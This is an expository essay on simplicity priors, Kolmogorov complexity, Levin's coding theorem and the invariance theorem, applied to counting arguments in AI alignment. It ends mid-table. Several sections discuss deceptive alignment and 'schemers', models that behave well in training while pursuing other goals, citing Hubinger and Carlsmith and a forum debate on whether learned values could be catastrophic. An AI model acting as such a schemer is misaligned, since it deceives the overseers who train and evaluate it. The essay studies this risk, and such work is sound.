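# Simplicity priors over learned functions and the chance of hitting one specified target

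## Functions, priors and what it means to hit a target by chance

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over functions that makes simple functions more likely than complicated ones. The idea comes from statistics and the theory of computation, where it formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. Researchers who study neural networks use it to describe what training tends to produce. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Many functions give the right answers on those examples but differ on other inputs. The chance that a network learns the particular function its designer had in mind therefore depends partly on how likely each function was before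 training.

### Seven bits in, one bit out

A function here is an assignment of an output to every possible input, regardless of how the outputs are computed. Boolean functions are the easiest kind to count. They take n bits, each 0 or 1, and return a single bit. There are 2^n possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. With n = 2, there are 4 inputs and 16 functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, work mostly with n = 7, which gives 128 inputs and 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. Each of these functions can be written as a column of 128 zeros and ones.

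The target function is the one function that a designer wants and names in advance. Suppose it is the majority function, which outputs 1 when at least four of the seven bits are 1. If 128 tosses of a fair coin fill in a column, every column is equally likely, so the chance of getting the majority function is 1 in 2^128, or about 2.9 × 10^-39. A machine drawing a billion columns every second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of hitting the target even once.

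A designer would usually be content with more than one function, and the acceptable set contains all of these functions. If one wrong entry in the column does no harm, the set has 129 members (the majority function and the 128 functions that differ from it in a single place), and the odds improve by a factor of 129. The odds are still hopeless, but acceptable sets can be much larger.

### Functions, programs, weights and goals

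Claims about what a learner will produce often start from the words "most" or "many more", and the noun that follows makes a large difference.

There are finitely many functions of seven bits but infinitely many programs that compute them, because a programmer can always add another step that does nothing. Simply counting programs is therefore useless, so theorists weight them by length. If we feed a computer random bits until they form a complete program, we get a particular program of length L bits with probability 2^-L. The probability of an output is the sum of these terms over every program that produces it. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* defines algorithmic probability as this sum. A function gets a large share of the probability if many short programs compute it, and very little if only long programs do.

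Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. Their test network has seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, which gives it 2,001 parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are about 2^64,032 settings for only 2^128 functions. On average, about 2^63,904 settings produce each function, but nothing in the construction divides the settings evenly among the functions.

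A smaller network shows how uneven the sharing can be. The perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results and one further number (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is positive. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports how often each function appeared across all 2^24 (about 17 million) settings of a perceptron with seven inputs, where each weight and the bias could take eight values from -3.5 to 3.5. Part of this count can be done by hand. If the weights and bias are all positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for every input. Four of the eight values are positive, so this happens in 4^8 = 65,536 settings. A random setting therefore gives the function "always 1" with a probability of at least 1 in 256, whereas choosing each of the 128 outputs by coin toss gives it with a probability of 1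 in 2^128.

The same perceptron has 2^24 settings, so it can compute at most 2^24 functions, and nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions have probability zero. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, is one of these, even though it takes only a few words to describe.

Goals are harder to count than any of these. A column of bits has no goal in any interesting sense, so a different example is needed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are different goals that earn exactly the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two goals lead the agent to different places. Many functions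 can also share one goal, since a clumsy door-seeker and a skilful one take different routes. And there is no standard list of goals to count, because "something red" can be divided into crimson things and scarlet things, and those can be divided further.

A trained system may not have a goal over and above its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-objective only for a criterion that a trained system uses to search among possible outputs. They distinguish this from the objective an observer could infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has an inferred objective in a trivial sense. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), regard talk of goals as a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. If they are right, counting goals means counting descriptions, and it is unclear why each description should count as a separate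 candidate in training.

### Before and after the data

A prior is the probability that a sampling or learning process assigns to each function before it sees any data. The coin-tossing process has a uniform prior, with probability 2^-128 for every column. The network prior is the distribution over the functions a network computes when its weights are drawn at random. The perceptron's probability of at least 1 in 256 for "always 1" is one entry in such a prior.

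To say that a prior favours simple functions, one needs a measure of simplicity. The usual measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f in some fixed language. "Always 1" has a very short program in any ordinary language, and the majority function needs perhaps a line. A column of coin tosses almost always lacks any pattern that a program could exploit, so its shortest program is essentially the column plus an instruction to look up the answer, a little over 128 bits in all. No algorithm can compute K(f) for every f, so experimenters use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues measure how well a standard compression method shrinks a function's column.

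Under a simplicity prior, a function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit of description length. A function whose shortest program is 30 bits long is about a thousand times as probable as one whose shortest program is 40 bits long. The random-program process described above has this property, but nobody can compute the resulting probabilities exactly, which Legg and Vitanyi list as its main drawback. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a forum post about AI alignment, uses a distribution of this kind to model the values an AI agent might acquire in training. This is a modelling choice, and experiments would have to show whether real networks have anything like this prior.

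Suppose the designer reveals the correct output for 64 of the 128 inputs. To get the posterior, we rule out every function that gets any of the 64 wrong and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that the remaining functions all fit such data equally well, so any difference in probability between two of them comes entirely from the prior.

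In the example, 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) survive, one for each way of filling in the other 64 entries. They remain equally likely under the uniform prior, so the probability of the majority function rises from 2.9 × 10^-39 to about 5.4 × 10^-20, which is still too small to be of practical use. For any input outside the 64, exactly half of the survivors output 1 and half output 0, so a learner with a uniform prior has learned nothing about the inputs it has not seen. Mingard and colleagues included such a learner in their comparison, and it did no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

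### Training

The most literal way to sample from a network's posterior is guess-and-check, which means drawing random weights until the network fits all the training data. The functions found this way follow the posterior exactly. But if each draw were only as likely to fit the data as a uniformly random column, fitting 64 examples would take about 1.8 × 10^19 attempts on average. A network whose prior favours the pattern in the data would need fewer, but the method is still infeasible for networks of practical size.

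Engineers use gradient descent instead. The network starts with random weights. The training program measures how wrong the network's answers are with a score called the loss, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. In the common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a few randomly chosen examples. The network with 2,001 weights takes many of these small steps to get all 64 answers right. Gradient descent doesn't draw a function from a distribution, but its starting point is random, so different runs can end at different functions, and one can ask how often each function turns up.

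Generalisation is success on inputs outside the training set. If the 64 training examples were chosen at random, and the trained network gets 60 of the other 64 inputs right, its generalisation error is 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent. The unseen inputs here are of the same kind as the seen ones, because the split was random.

Suppose instead that the training data contain only the 84 inputs on which the first bit agrees with the majority. "Copy the first bit" and the majority function both get all 84 right, but they give opposite answers on the remaining 44 inputs. Those 44 are off-distribution, meaning that the training data contain nothing like them and do not determine what the output should be. A designer who tested the network only on inputs like the 84 could not tell which rule it had learned. The red doors example has the same problem, with goals in place of columns.

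### The counting argument

The premise of a counting argument is that many more candidates have property X than lack it. The conclusion is that the selected candidate probably has X, unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

This reasoning is sound for the column of coin tosses. All but one of the 2^128 columns differ from the majority function, and each column is equally likely, so the tosses will almost certainly produce a different one. The same reasoning gives a badly wrong answer for the perceptron and the function "always 1". Again, all but one of the 2^128 functions differ from the target, but a random setting of the weights produces "always 1" with probability at least 1/256, because random weights do not select every function with equal probability.

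Belrose and Pope trace counting arguments back to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome the same probability in the absence of a reason to favour some. They object that the rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety*, another forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much the answers can differ. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies which of these procedures "random"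 refers to.

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, the issue grew out of a question Hubinger and colleagues posed in 2019 about which objective a trained system ends up with when several fit its training equally well. Evan Hubinger returned to it in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where he described simplicity as how carefully one has to aim to hit one exact model among all possible models, and estimated it by counting the models of each type. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) then considered a related count of goals as a reason to worry about schemers, which are hypothetical models that behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal. He also warned that such counts can leave out the selection pressure from training.

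Two questions must be settled before we can use a count like this to learn much about a trained network. The first is whether weighting functions by simplicity gives the named target a substantial probability. It clearly raises the probability of the majority function, which has a short description. But a designer's real target may need a very long description, and a prior can strongly favour simple functions while giving almost no probability to any particular complicated one. The second question is whether training resembles a random draw. The probabilities in this section describe processes that pick columns, programs or weights at random, and they apply to gradient descent only to the extent that it reaches each function about as often as such a process would.

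## How a simplicity prior divides its probability among functions

To find out how a simplicity prior affects the chance of hitting a target with a long description, we need to know how it divides its probability among all the functions. We can work this out mostly by counting. Every function considered here has finitely many inputs, so its outputs form a finite string of bits, and theorems about bit strings apply to it directly.

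### Free bits

Suppose a computer reads its program from a 10-bit tape. It reads one bit at a time from the left and stops once it has a complete program, so the rest of the tape has no effect. If a program has 3 bits, the other 7 can take any values, so 2^7 = 128 of the 1,024 possible tapes begin with that program, or one in eight. A 6-bit program leaves only 4 bits free, so 16 tapes begin with it, or one in 64.

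A program of k bits leaves N − k bits of an N-bit tape free, so it begins 2^(N−k) of the 2^N tapes, a share of 2^-k. This share is the same for any N, provided the program fits on the tape. Every tape counts equally, and short programs get a larger share only because they leave more bits free.

The effect becomes enormous at the scale of a real computer's memory. As a simplification, suppose a neural network has one megabyte of memory (8 million bits) and can hold any program that fits. It could get the training data right by storing all the answers in a lookup table. If the table takes half a megabyte, the other 4 million bits can hold anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of this network. It could also use a one-kilobyte program that works the answers out, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free and gives 2^7,992,000 versions. Someone who picked at random from all these networks would almost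 never get a lookup table. Experiments have to show whether the spare weights of an actual network resemble these free bits.

The forum post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* raises the possibility that this prior counts simplicity twice. The Solomonoff prior gives a k-bit program a weight of 2^-k. But a 1,000-bit program already has close to 2^1000 variants of 2,000 bits, made by adding "dead code" that the computer never executes. Shorter programs have many more of these variants, so they seem to have an advantage even without a penalty for length.

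The arithmetic in the replies shows that it isn't. Each 2,000-bit variant has a weight of only 2^-2000. Together they contribute 2^-1000 × 2^-G, where G is the number of bits needed to mark off the dead code from the live code. If G is 20, they raise the program's weight by about one part in a million. Counting padded programs equally gives nearly the same prior as giving each unpadded program of k bits a weight of 2^-k. The post proposed weighting all programs below some huge length equally (it suggests 10^90 bytes), and its author expected this to differ very little from Solomonoff's prior in practice.

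The factor of 2^-k doesn't depend on padding. This matters because many compilers reject a program with junk at the end, which leaves no free bits to count. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a machine that draws a random bit only when it needs to read another one. It leaves no tape unused, and a given k-bit program still comes up with probability 2^-k.

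### Programs that mark their own end

Both versions of the argument assume that programs are self-delimiting, meaning that the computer can detect where each one ends. No complete program can then be the beginning of a longer one, because the computer would stop before it reached the extra bits.

Bédard describes Solomonoff's original proposal as a monkey at a computer instead of a typewriter, where the probability of an output is the chance that the monkey's random typing is a program for it. The problem is that these probabilities add up to infinity if any string of bits may count as a program. There are 2^n strings of length n, each with a weight of 2^-n, so, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) points out, the strings of each length contribute 1 to the sum, and there are infinitely many lengths. Even a single output can have infinite weight, because some programs print it whatever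 input follows them. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Solomonoff's 1964 presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin supplied the formal framework around 1970.

Self-delimiting programs solve the problem because their lengths obey the Kraft inequality. If l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on are the lengths of a set of programs, none of which is the beginning of another, then

2^(-l₁) + 2^(-l₂) + 2^(-l₃) + … ≤ 1.

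The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, so their weights of 2^(−length) sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Because the total is already 1, no fifth program can be added. Every other string of bits either begins with one of these four or is the beginning of one.

The proof turns each infinitely long tape into a number between 0 and 1 by putting a binary point in front of it. The tapes that begin with 10 fill the interval from 0.5 to 0.75, which has length 1/4. In the same way, the tapes that begin with any given k-bit program fill an interval of length 2^-k. Two of these intervals can overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which the rules forbid. Since the intervals all lie between 0 and 1 and don't overlap, their lengths add up to at most 1.

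Conversely, given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can find programs of those lengths by laying the intervals out from left to right, longest first.

Self-delimitation makes programs slightly longer. A program that prints an arbitrary string x of n bits must contain those bits and also specify how many there are. Bédard shows that K(x) is therefore at most n + K(n) plus a constant, where K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe n. This is why the shortest program for a patternless column of 128 bits is a little longer than 128 bits.

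### Many programs for one function

Write |p| for the length of program p. In symbols, the algorithmic probability of a function f, which theorists also call its universal a priori probability, is

P(f) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that compute f.

Summed over all functions, this comes to less than 1, since some random programs run forever and compute nothing.

The shortest program for f has length K(f) and contributes 2^-K(f) to P(f), so P(f) is at least that large and could be larger. If f has three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer, these seven programs contribute 3 × 2^-K(f) + 4 × 2^-(K(f)+1), which is 5 × 2^-K(f). Bédard uses this example to raise the worry that a function with a long description might still be quite probable, if some complicated functions had millions of programs of nearly minimal length and others had still more.

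Levin's coding theorem rules this out. It states that there is a constant c such that, for every f,

2^-K(f) ≤ P(f) ≤ c × 2^-K(f).

The constant depends on the programming language but not on the function. Up to this constant factor, a function's probability therefore depends only on the length of its shortest program. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) credits the theorem to Levin, who proved it for strings.

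*A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) states that if m programs of length n all produce the same string, then some program of length about n − log₂ m also produces it. For example, 1,024 programs of 50 bits have a combined weight of 2^10 × 2^-50 = 2^-40. By the theorem, a program of about 40 bits, plus a constant, produces the same string and has roughly the same weight by itself. So if a function's shortest program is 50 bits long, the function cannot have a very large number of 50-bit programs.

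Bédard finds the shorter program by constructing a machine that runs every program side by side, a few steps at a time, and keeps a running total of the weight found for each output. When the total for some output reaches 2^-40, the machine reserves a 41-bit address for that output. If the total later reaches 2^-39, the machine reserves a 40-bit address as well, and so on. The addresses reserved for an output never take up a larger share of the address space than its algorithmic probability, and these probabilities sum to at most 1, so by the Kraft inequality the machine cannot run out of addresses. An output whose total settles just above 2^-40 therefore has a 41-bit address. The address and a fixed description of the machine together form a program that prints the output, so the output's description length is at most 41 bits plus a constant.

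Any single program much longer than the shortest one therefore contributes little to a string's probability. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) shows that if a program is k bits longer than the shortest, its share of that probability is at most a constant times 2^-k. Many long programs can together contribute more, as the dead-code variants do, but the coding theorem limits their total to a fixed multiple of the shortest program's contribution.

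Banerjee also shows that the result holds beyond programs that print strings. One can instead randomly draw the description of a reversible rule that shuffles all finite strings but leaves exactly one in place, and treat that string as the output. If a computer can construct a suitable rule for every string, each string has the same probability as before, up to a constant factor.

### Levels and their members

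The coding theorem gives a function's probability from its description length. The next step is to count the functions at each length.

There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so there are 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of length k or less. Each string is a program for at most one function, so fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have a description length of k or less. The true number is lower because many strings are not valid programs and many valid programs compute the same function.

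The number of short programs limits how many functions a simplicity prior can make much more probable. There are 2^128 functions of seven bits but fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one function in 2^28, or about one in 268 million, has a description length below 100. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the general rule that fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. By the coding theorem, every function with a description length of at least 100 has a probability of at most c × 2^-100, or about c × 7.9 × 10^-31. Replacing coin tosses with a simplicity prior greatly raises the probability of the majority function, "always 1" and other functions with short descriptions, but almost all other functions gain very little.

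The prior gives complicated functions a non-negligible combined weight because there are so many of them. Most strings of n bits have a description length close to n + K(n) (*Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity*, 2012). Each such string has a weight of about 2^-(n+K(n)), and there are about 2^n of them, so together they weigh about 2^-K(n), where K(n) grows very slowly. A crude self-delimiting code can express n in about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, so the combined weight of all n-bit strings is at least about 1/(2n²), up to a constant.

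With that estimate, all strings of 100 bits have a combined weight of about 1 in 20,000, and all strings of 1,000 bits have a combined weight of about 1 in 2 million, which is 100 times smaller. The weight of one typical string falls by a further factor of 2^900, or about 8 × 10^270, because the combined weight is divided among 2^900 times as many strings.

According to one reply in the double-counting discussion, exponential decay is the mildest possible penalty on length, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length and any probability distribution over them must therefore fall at least exponentially. This is true on average. If 2^k programs share a total probability of at most 1, their average probability is at most 2^-k under any prior, even one that doesn't favour simplicity. The claim need not hold for each individual program, since a prior can give half its probability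 to one particular 100-bit program.

### A toy prior

Nobody can calculate P(f) exactly, so a worked example needs a simpler prior of the same shape. Suppose we draw a length k from 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probability 1/(k(k+1)), then toss a fair coin k times to get a string of that length. Each string stands for the shortest description of a different function.

The probabilities of the lengths add up to 1. Each probability 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so in the sum (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … everything cancels except the first 1. Lengths 1 through n have a total probability of 1 − 1/(n+1), so half of all draws have length 1, 90 per cent have a length below 10, and 99 per cent have a length below 100.

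Suppose the target is a particular 100-bit string chosen before the draw. A draw has length 100 with probability 1/10,100, and a draw of that length matches the target with probability 2^-100. The probability of drawing the target is therefore about 7.8 × 10^-35.

| Length k | Chance that a draw has length k | Chance of one named string of length k | Expected number of draws to hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
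| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 110 | 8.9 × 10^-6 | 112,640 |
| 30 | 1 in 930 | 1.0 × 10^-12 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,100 | 7.8 × 10^-35 | 1.3 × 10^34 |
| 300 | 1 in 90,300 | 5.4 × 10^-96 | 1.8 × 10^95 |

Draws miss the 100-bit target in two ways. Usually they are too simple: 99 draws in 100 are shorter than the target. And when a draw does have the right length, it is one of about 1.3 × 10^30 equally likely strings, all but one of them wrong. (About one draw in 101 is longer than the target and misses it for that reason.)

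The target's probability is low much more because there are so many strings than because the prior prefers short ones. If all lengths from 1 to 1,000 are equally likely, the probability rises tenfold, to 7.9 × 10^-34. If every draw has length 100, the same as the target, the prior no longer prefers simplicity at all and the probability is 7.9 × 10^-31. This is the highest probability that any distribution over lengths can give the target, and it is still negligible.

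Some decline with length is also unavoidable. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that no uniform prior exists over infinitely many models, so a statistician who wants to treat them as equally as possible should pick a prior that falls off slowly. One of its suggestions is a prior that is flat up to some large number and then falls in proportion to k^-2, which is roughly how the toy prior's probability varies with length. Half the draws from the toy prior have length 1, but the decline is so slow that very long strings turn up often enough to make the average length infinite. Any particular very long string is still almost never drawn.

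### How many draws, and for which targets

If each draw hits the target with probability p, the expected number of draws until the first hit is 1/p. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes the universal prior as the probability of guessing a halting program for the output, so each draw is one guess. By the coding theorem, the expected number of guesses is between 2^K(f)/c and 2^K(f), for a constant c. Each additional bit in the target's shortest description doubles both bounds.

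Because of the doubling, a modest increase in length turns an easy target into a practically impossible one. At a billion draws per second from the toy prior, hitting a specified 30-bit string takes about 17 minutes on average. A 50-bit string takes about 90 years, and a 100-bit string takes about 4 × 10^17 years, some 30 million times the age of the universe.

The claim that a simplicity prior almost never hits a non-trivial target is true only if "non-trivial" means that the target's description length, K(f), is well above log₂ M, where M is the number of draws. The chance of at least one hit in M draws is at most M × P(f), which is at most c × M × 2^-K(f). If K(f) exceeds log₂ M by 20 bits, the chance is below c in a million. If K(f) is smaller than log₂ M, a hit is quite likely, unless the shortfall is only a few bits. A billion draws per second since the Big Bang comes to about 2^88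 draws, so with that many draws a hit becomes unlikely at somewhere around 90 bits. For a single draw, which is the closer comparison to training a network once, 20 bits are enough to make a hit very unlikely.

These are small numbers by the standards of ordinary software. At eight bits per character, 100 bits is about a dozen characters. A target such as the majority function can look complicated and still be trivial in this sense, because only the length of its program counts. That length depends on the language, and a language with a built-in command for the target would make it very short.

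The target must also be a single function named in advance. In the toy prior, one draw in 100 has length 100 or more, so someone who wants any complicated string will soon get one. The string they get had a tiny probability beforehand, but that is unremarkable because some string had to come up. A designer has better odds than these figures suggest if they would accept any of a large set of functions, or if they have training data to rule functions out.

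A result in Bédard's notes limits how far any other prior can improve on the universal probability P(f). If a computer can approximate a prior from below, and r bits are enough to tell the reference computer how to sample from it, then the prior gives every function f a probability of at most 2^r × P(f). If such a prior gives a complicated target f a probability of one half, P(f) must be at least 2^-(r+1). By the coding theorem, P(f) is also at most c × 2^-K(f). So r must be at least K(f) minus a constant, which means the prior takes about as many bits to describe as the target does.

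## How the choice of language and the size of the target change the odds

When we call a function improbable under a simplicity prior, we assume a particular language for measuring its description length and count only that exact function as a hit. Changing the language or enlarging the target can turn very low odds into good ones.

### Interpreters and constants

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree about description length. A language is universal if its programs can carry out any computation at all. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every function f,

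|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that runs V code. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for f gives a U program for f, so K_U(f) is at most K_V(f) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. In Bédard's version, the universal machine has a numbered list of all machines, and each program begins with the number of the machine to simulate.

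The constant is the same for every f, so it hardly matters when a function's description is millions of bits long. It can matter much more for probabilities, because an additive constant in description length becomes a multiplicative constant in probability, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes. With c = 100, the probabilities that two languages assign to a function can differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a bound for priors with weights of 2^-K(f), rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling can contribute a second factor of 2^c, so the bound is 4^c, or about a million when c is 10.

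Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is reassuring only if we choose the languages before the string. For two fixed languages, the description lengths per symbol converge as strings get longer. But if we start from one particular string and then choose the languages, the difference between its two description lengths "can be literally anything", and so can the ratio of the probabilities.

### A language built around one function

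The forum post that modelled an AI agent's values with a simplicity prior is about how likely training is to produce a catastrophic set of values. It contains a proof that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of such an event arbitrarily high or low.

Given an ordinary universal machine U and a number k, we can build a machine that favours a chosen function f. The new machine reads up to k bits of its tape. If it reads a 1, it immediately outputs f and stops. If all k bits are 0, it runs the rest of the tape as a program for U.

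The new machine is universal, since every program for U runs on it with k zeros in front. But only one random tape in 2^k begins with k zeros, and all the other tapes produce f. With k = 1, the shortest program for f is a single bit, and f has a probability of at least one half. With k = 10, its probability is at least 1,023 in 1,024, and every other function has 1/1,024 of the probability it had on U.

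Training data don't remove this dependence on the choice of language. If f fits the data, its posterior is at least as high as its prior, so a language that gives f a prior near 1 also gives it a posterior near 1. A language that instead favors another function that fits the data can push the posterior of f towards 0. Similarly, the choice of language can make any event, such as "the learned values are catastrophic", nearly certain or nearly impossible, as long as some of the functions that fit the data belong to the event and others do not.

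This is consistent with the invariance theorem. The new machine's language already contains a description of f, so programs for that machine don't have to include one. An interpreter for the new machine, written for U, must therefore contain the description. If f takes 100 bits on U and 1 bit on the new machine, the interpreter must be at least 99 bits long.

No language can make many functions probable at once. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so in any language at most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. There are 3.4 × 10^38 functions of seven bits, so any language makes nearly all of them improbable, but the choice of language determines which ones. A claim that a particular function is improbable therefore has to specify the language.

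A claim that a target is improbable can still hold across languages when the target's description is much longer than the interpreters. Suppose a target takes 1,000 bits in one language, and an interpreter for a second language takes 300 bits in the first. The target then takes at least 700 bits in the second language, and a random program has no realistic chance of computing it in either. Comparisons between functions depend more on the choice of language. If one function takes 400 bits and another takes 450, the first language makes the shorter one about 10^15 times as probable. But if each language has a 300-bit interpreter written in the other, the invariance theorem allows the order to be reversed in the second language.

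### Looking for a natural language

Philosophers had met this problem in the theory of induction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, another zero is more probable under the natural machine, but a one can be more probable under the gruesome machine. The theory gives no reason to expect a zero unless there is some reason to prefer the natural machine.

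Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that which models are simple always depends on the encoding. Counting adjustable parameters does not give an encoding-independent measure either. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, yet for any number of suitably placed points, each possible labelling has a value of α that fits it. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalize beyond its data. Expecting the right function to be short in a particular language is a substantive assumption about the world.

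They also discuss what might support such an assumption. The world itself might be simple, but they find that claim too strong to credit in such a general form. People also collect and organise data in ways that may introduce simple patterns. Or the assumption may hold only in certain domains, such as photographs, in which case researchers have to investigate each domain separately. Sterkenburg makes a related point about calling real learning methods approximations to Solomonoff's ideal. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and resource limits.

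One objection is that the machine built around f is rigged, since it has an extra part whose only purpose is to produce f and would work as well without that part. A rule against such machines could admit only those that have short interpreters on some ordinary reference machine. This would exclude the rigged machine if f is complicated, because the interpreter has to contain f. Requiring instead that the reference machine have a short interpreter on the new one would be nearly useless. With k = 10, that interpreter is ten zeros long, and f still has a probability of more than 99.9 per cent.

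*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that both requirements still leave a reference machine to be chosen. Averaging over machines also involves a choice, because each machine needs a weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) relates its main theorem to Leike and Hutter's earlier lemma that mixing a universal prior with another suitable prior gives another universal prior.

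The best reply is that the choice of language is partly arbitrary, but evidence makes it unimportant. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates, the sequence's description length sets a bound on the number of wrong predictions, so changing the language changes the bound only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that one can put existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data, and the combined string is then so long that the language barely affects the next prediction.

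This is a good answer for prediction, though even there it has limits. Sterkenburg reports that any two of these priors fail to converge on some sequences, and that the computable approximations people can run are not guaranteed to agree in general. AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions, has no invariance theorem. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Leike and Hutter showed that any policy in any environment can count as optimal on some universal machine. An agent with a bad prior may avoid the very actions whose results would correct it.

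The reply that evidence removes the influence of the language is even weaker for the chance of learning one named function. Evidence removes that influence by contradicting functions, and it cannot contradict only one of two functions that agree on all of it. For example, "copy the first bit" and the majority function agree on 84 of the 128 inputs. If a learner sees only those 84, the language alone sets the odds between the two functions, however many times the inputs are repeated.

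### Equal chances of what?

The principle of indifference cannot supply a neutral language, as the geometry behind Bertrand's three answers shows. Each side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is half a radius from the centre of the circle, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre.

If we choose the chord's endpoints at random, we can rotate the triangle so that one corner sits at one endpoint. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side when its other endpoint lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3. If we instead choose the chord's midpoint at random along a radius, the chord is longer than a side when the midpoint lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2. If we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc, it has to fall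 in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4. Each procedure is uniform over a different quantity, and each produces a different distribution over the chord's distance from the centre.

A simplicity prior treats each bit on a tape as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the language then maps tapes to functions. Changing the language therefore changes the odds of each function, even though the probabilities of the tapes stay the same. Sterkenburg notes that the bits don't have to be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Feeding universal machines bits from other computable distributions gives the same family of priors, but without the tidy connection between short descriptions and high probability.

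In a May 2026 exchange on the forum post that applied Bertrand's paradox to AI, a commenter granted that there are many ways to spread probability over the goals an AI system might have, but argued that goals friendly to humans would get a tiny share under almost all of them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. "Almost all" requires a way to weight the different ways of spreading probability, and there are many ways to choose that weighting too.

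The commenter then made the proposal more definite by considering all settings of an enormous neural network's weights, stored at a fixed precision. Some fraction of these would give a superintelligent system, the commenter argued, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those systems would be friendly, so making friendliness likely would require adding a great deal of specific information to the distribution. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point and agreed that counting provides some evidence, but replied with a comparison from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and the author guessed that most would produce blobs of brain, yet legs are easy to select for.

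The commenter is right about a single complicated function, since any prior that makes it likely takes about as many bits to describe as the function does. But an enormous number of different animals have legs, and a selection process can favour all of them without specifying any one in detail. The argument about information therefore does not apply directly to outcomes as broad as having legs. The author held that nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

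### From one function to an acceptable set

The probability of an acceptable set A is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

P(A) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f in A.

Suppose that 2^100 functions are equally likely and the designer would accept any of 2^90 of them. Each function has a probability of 2^-100, about 7.9 × 10^-31, so at one draw per second a particular one would take about 4 × 10^22 years to turn up on average. The acceptable functions together have a probability of 2^90 × 2^-100 = 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024, so one of them would turn up after about 17 minutes on average. Although it takes 100 bits to single out one function, a draw has to meet only 10 bits of requirements to be acceptable.

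The number of acceptable functions means little unless it is compared with the total number of possible functions. In the table, coin tosses set the 128 outputs of a function of seven bits. The designer wants the majority function but relaxes that requirement in various ways.

| What the designer requires | Acceptable functions | Chance of success |
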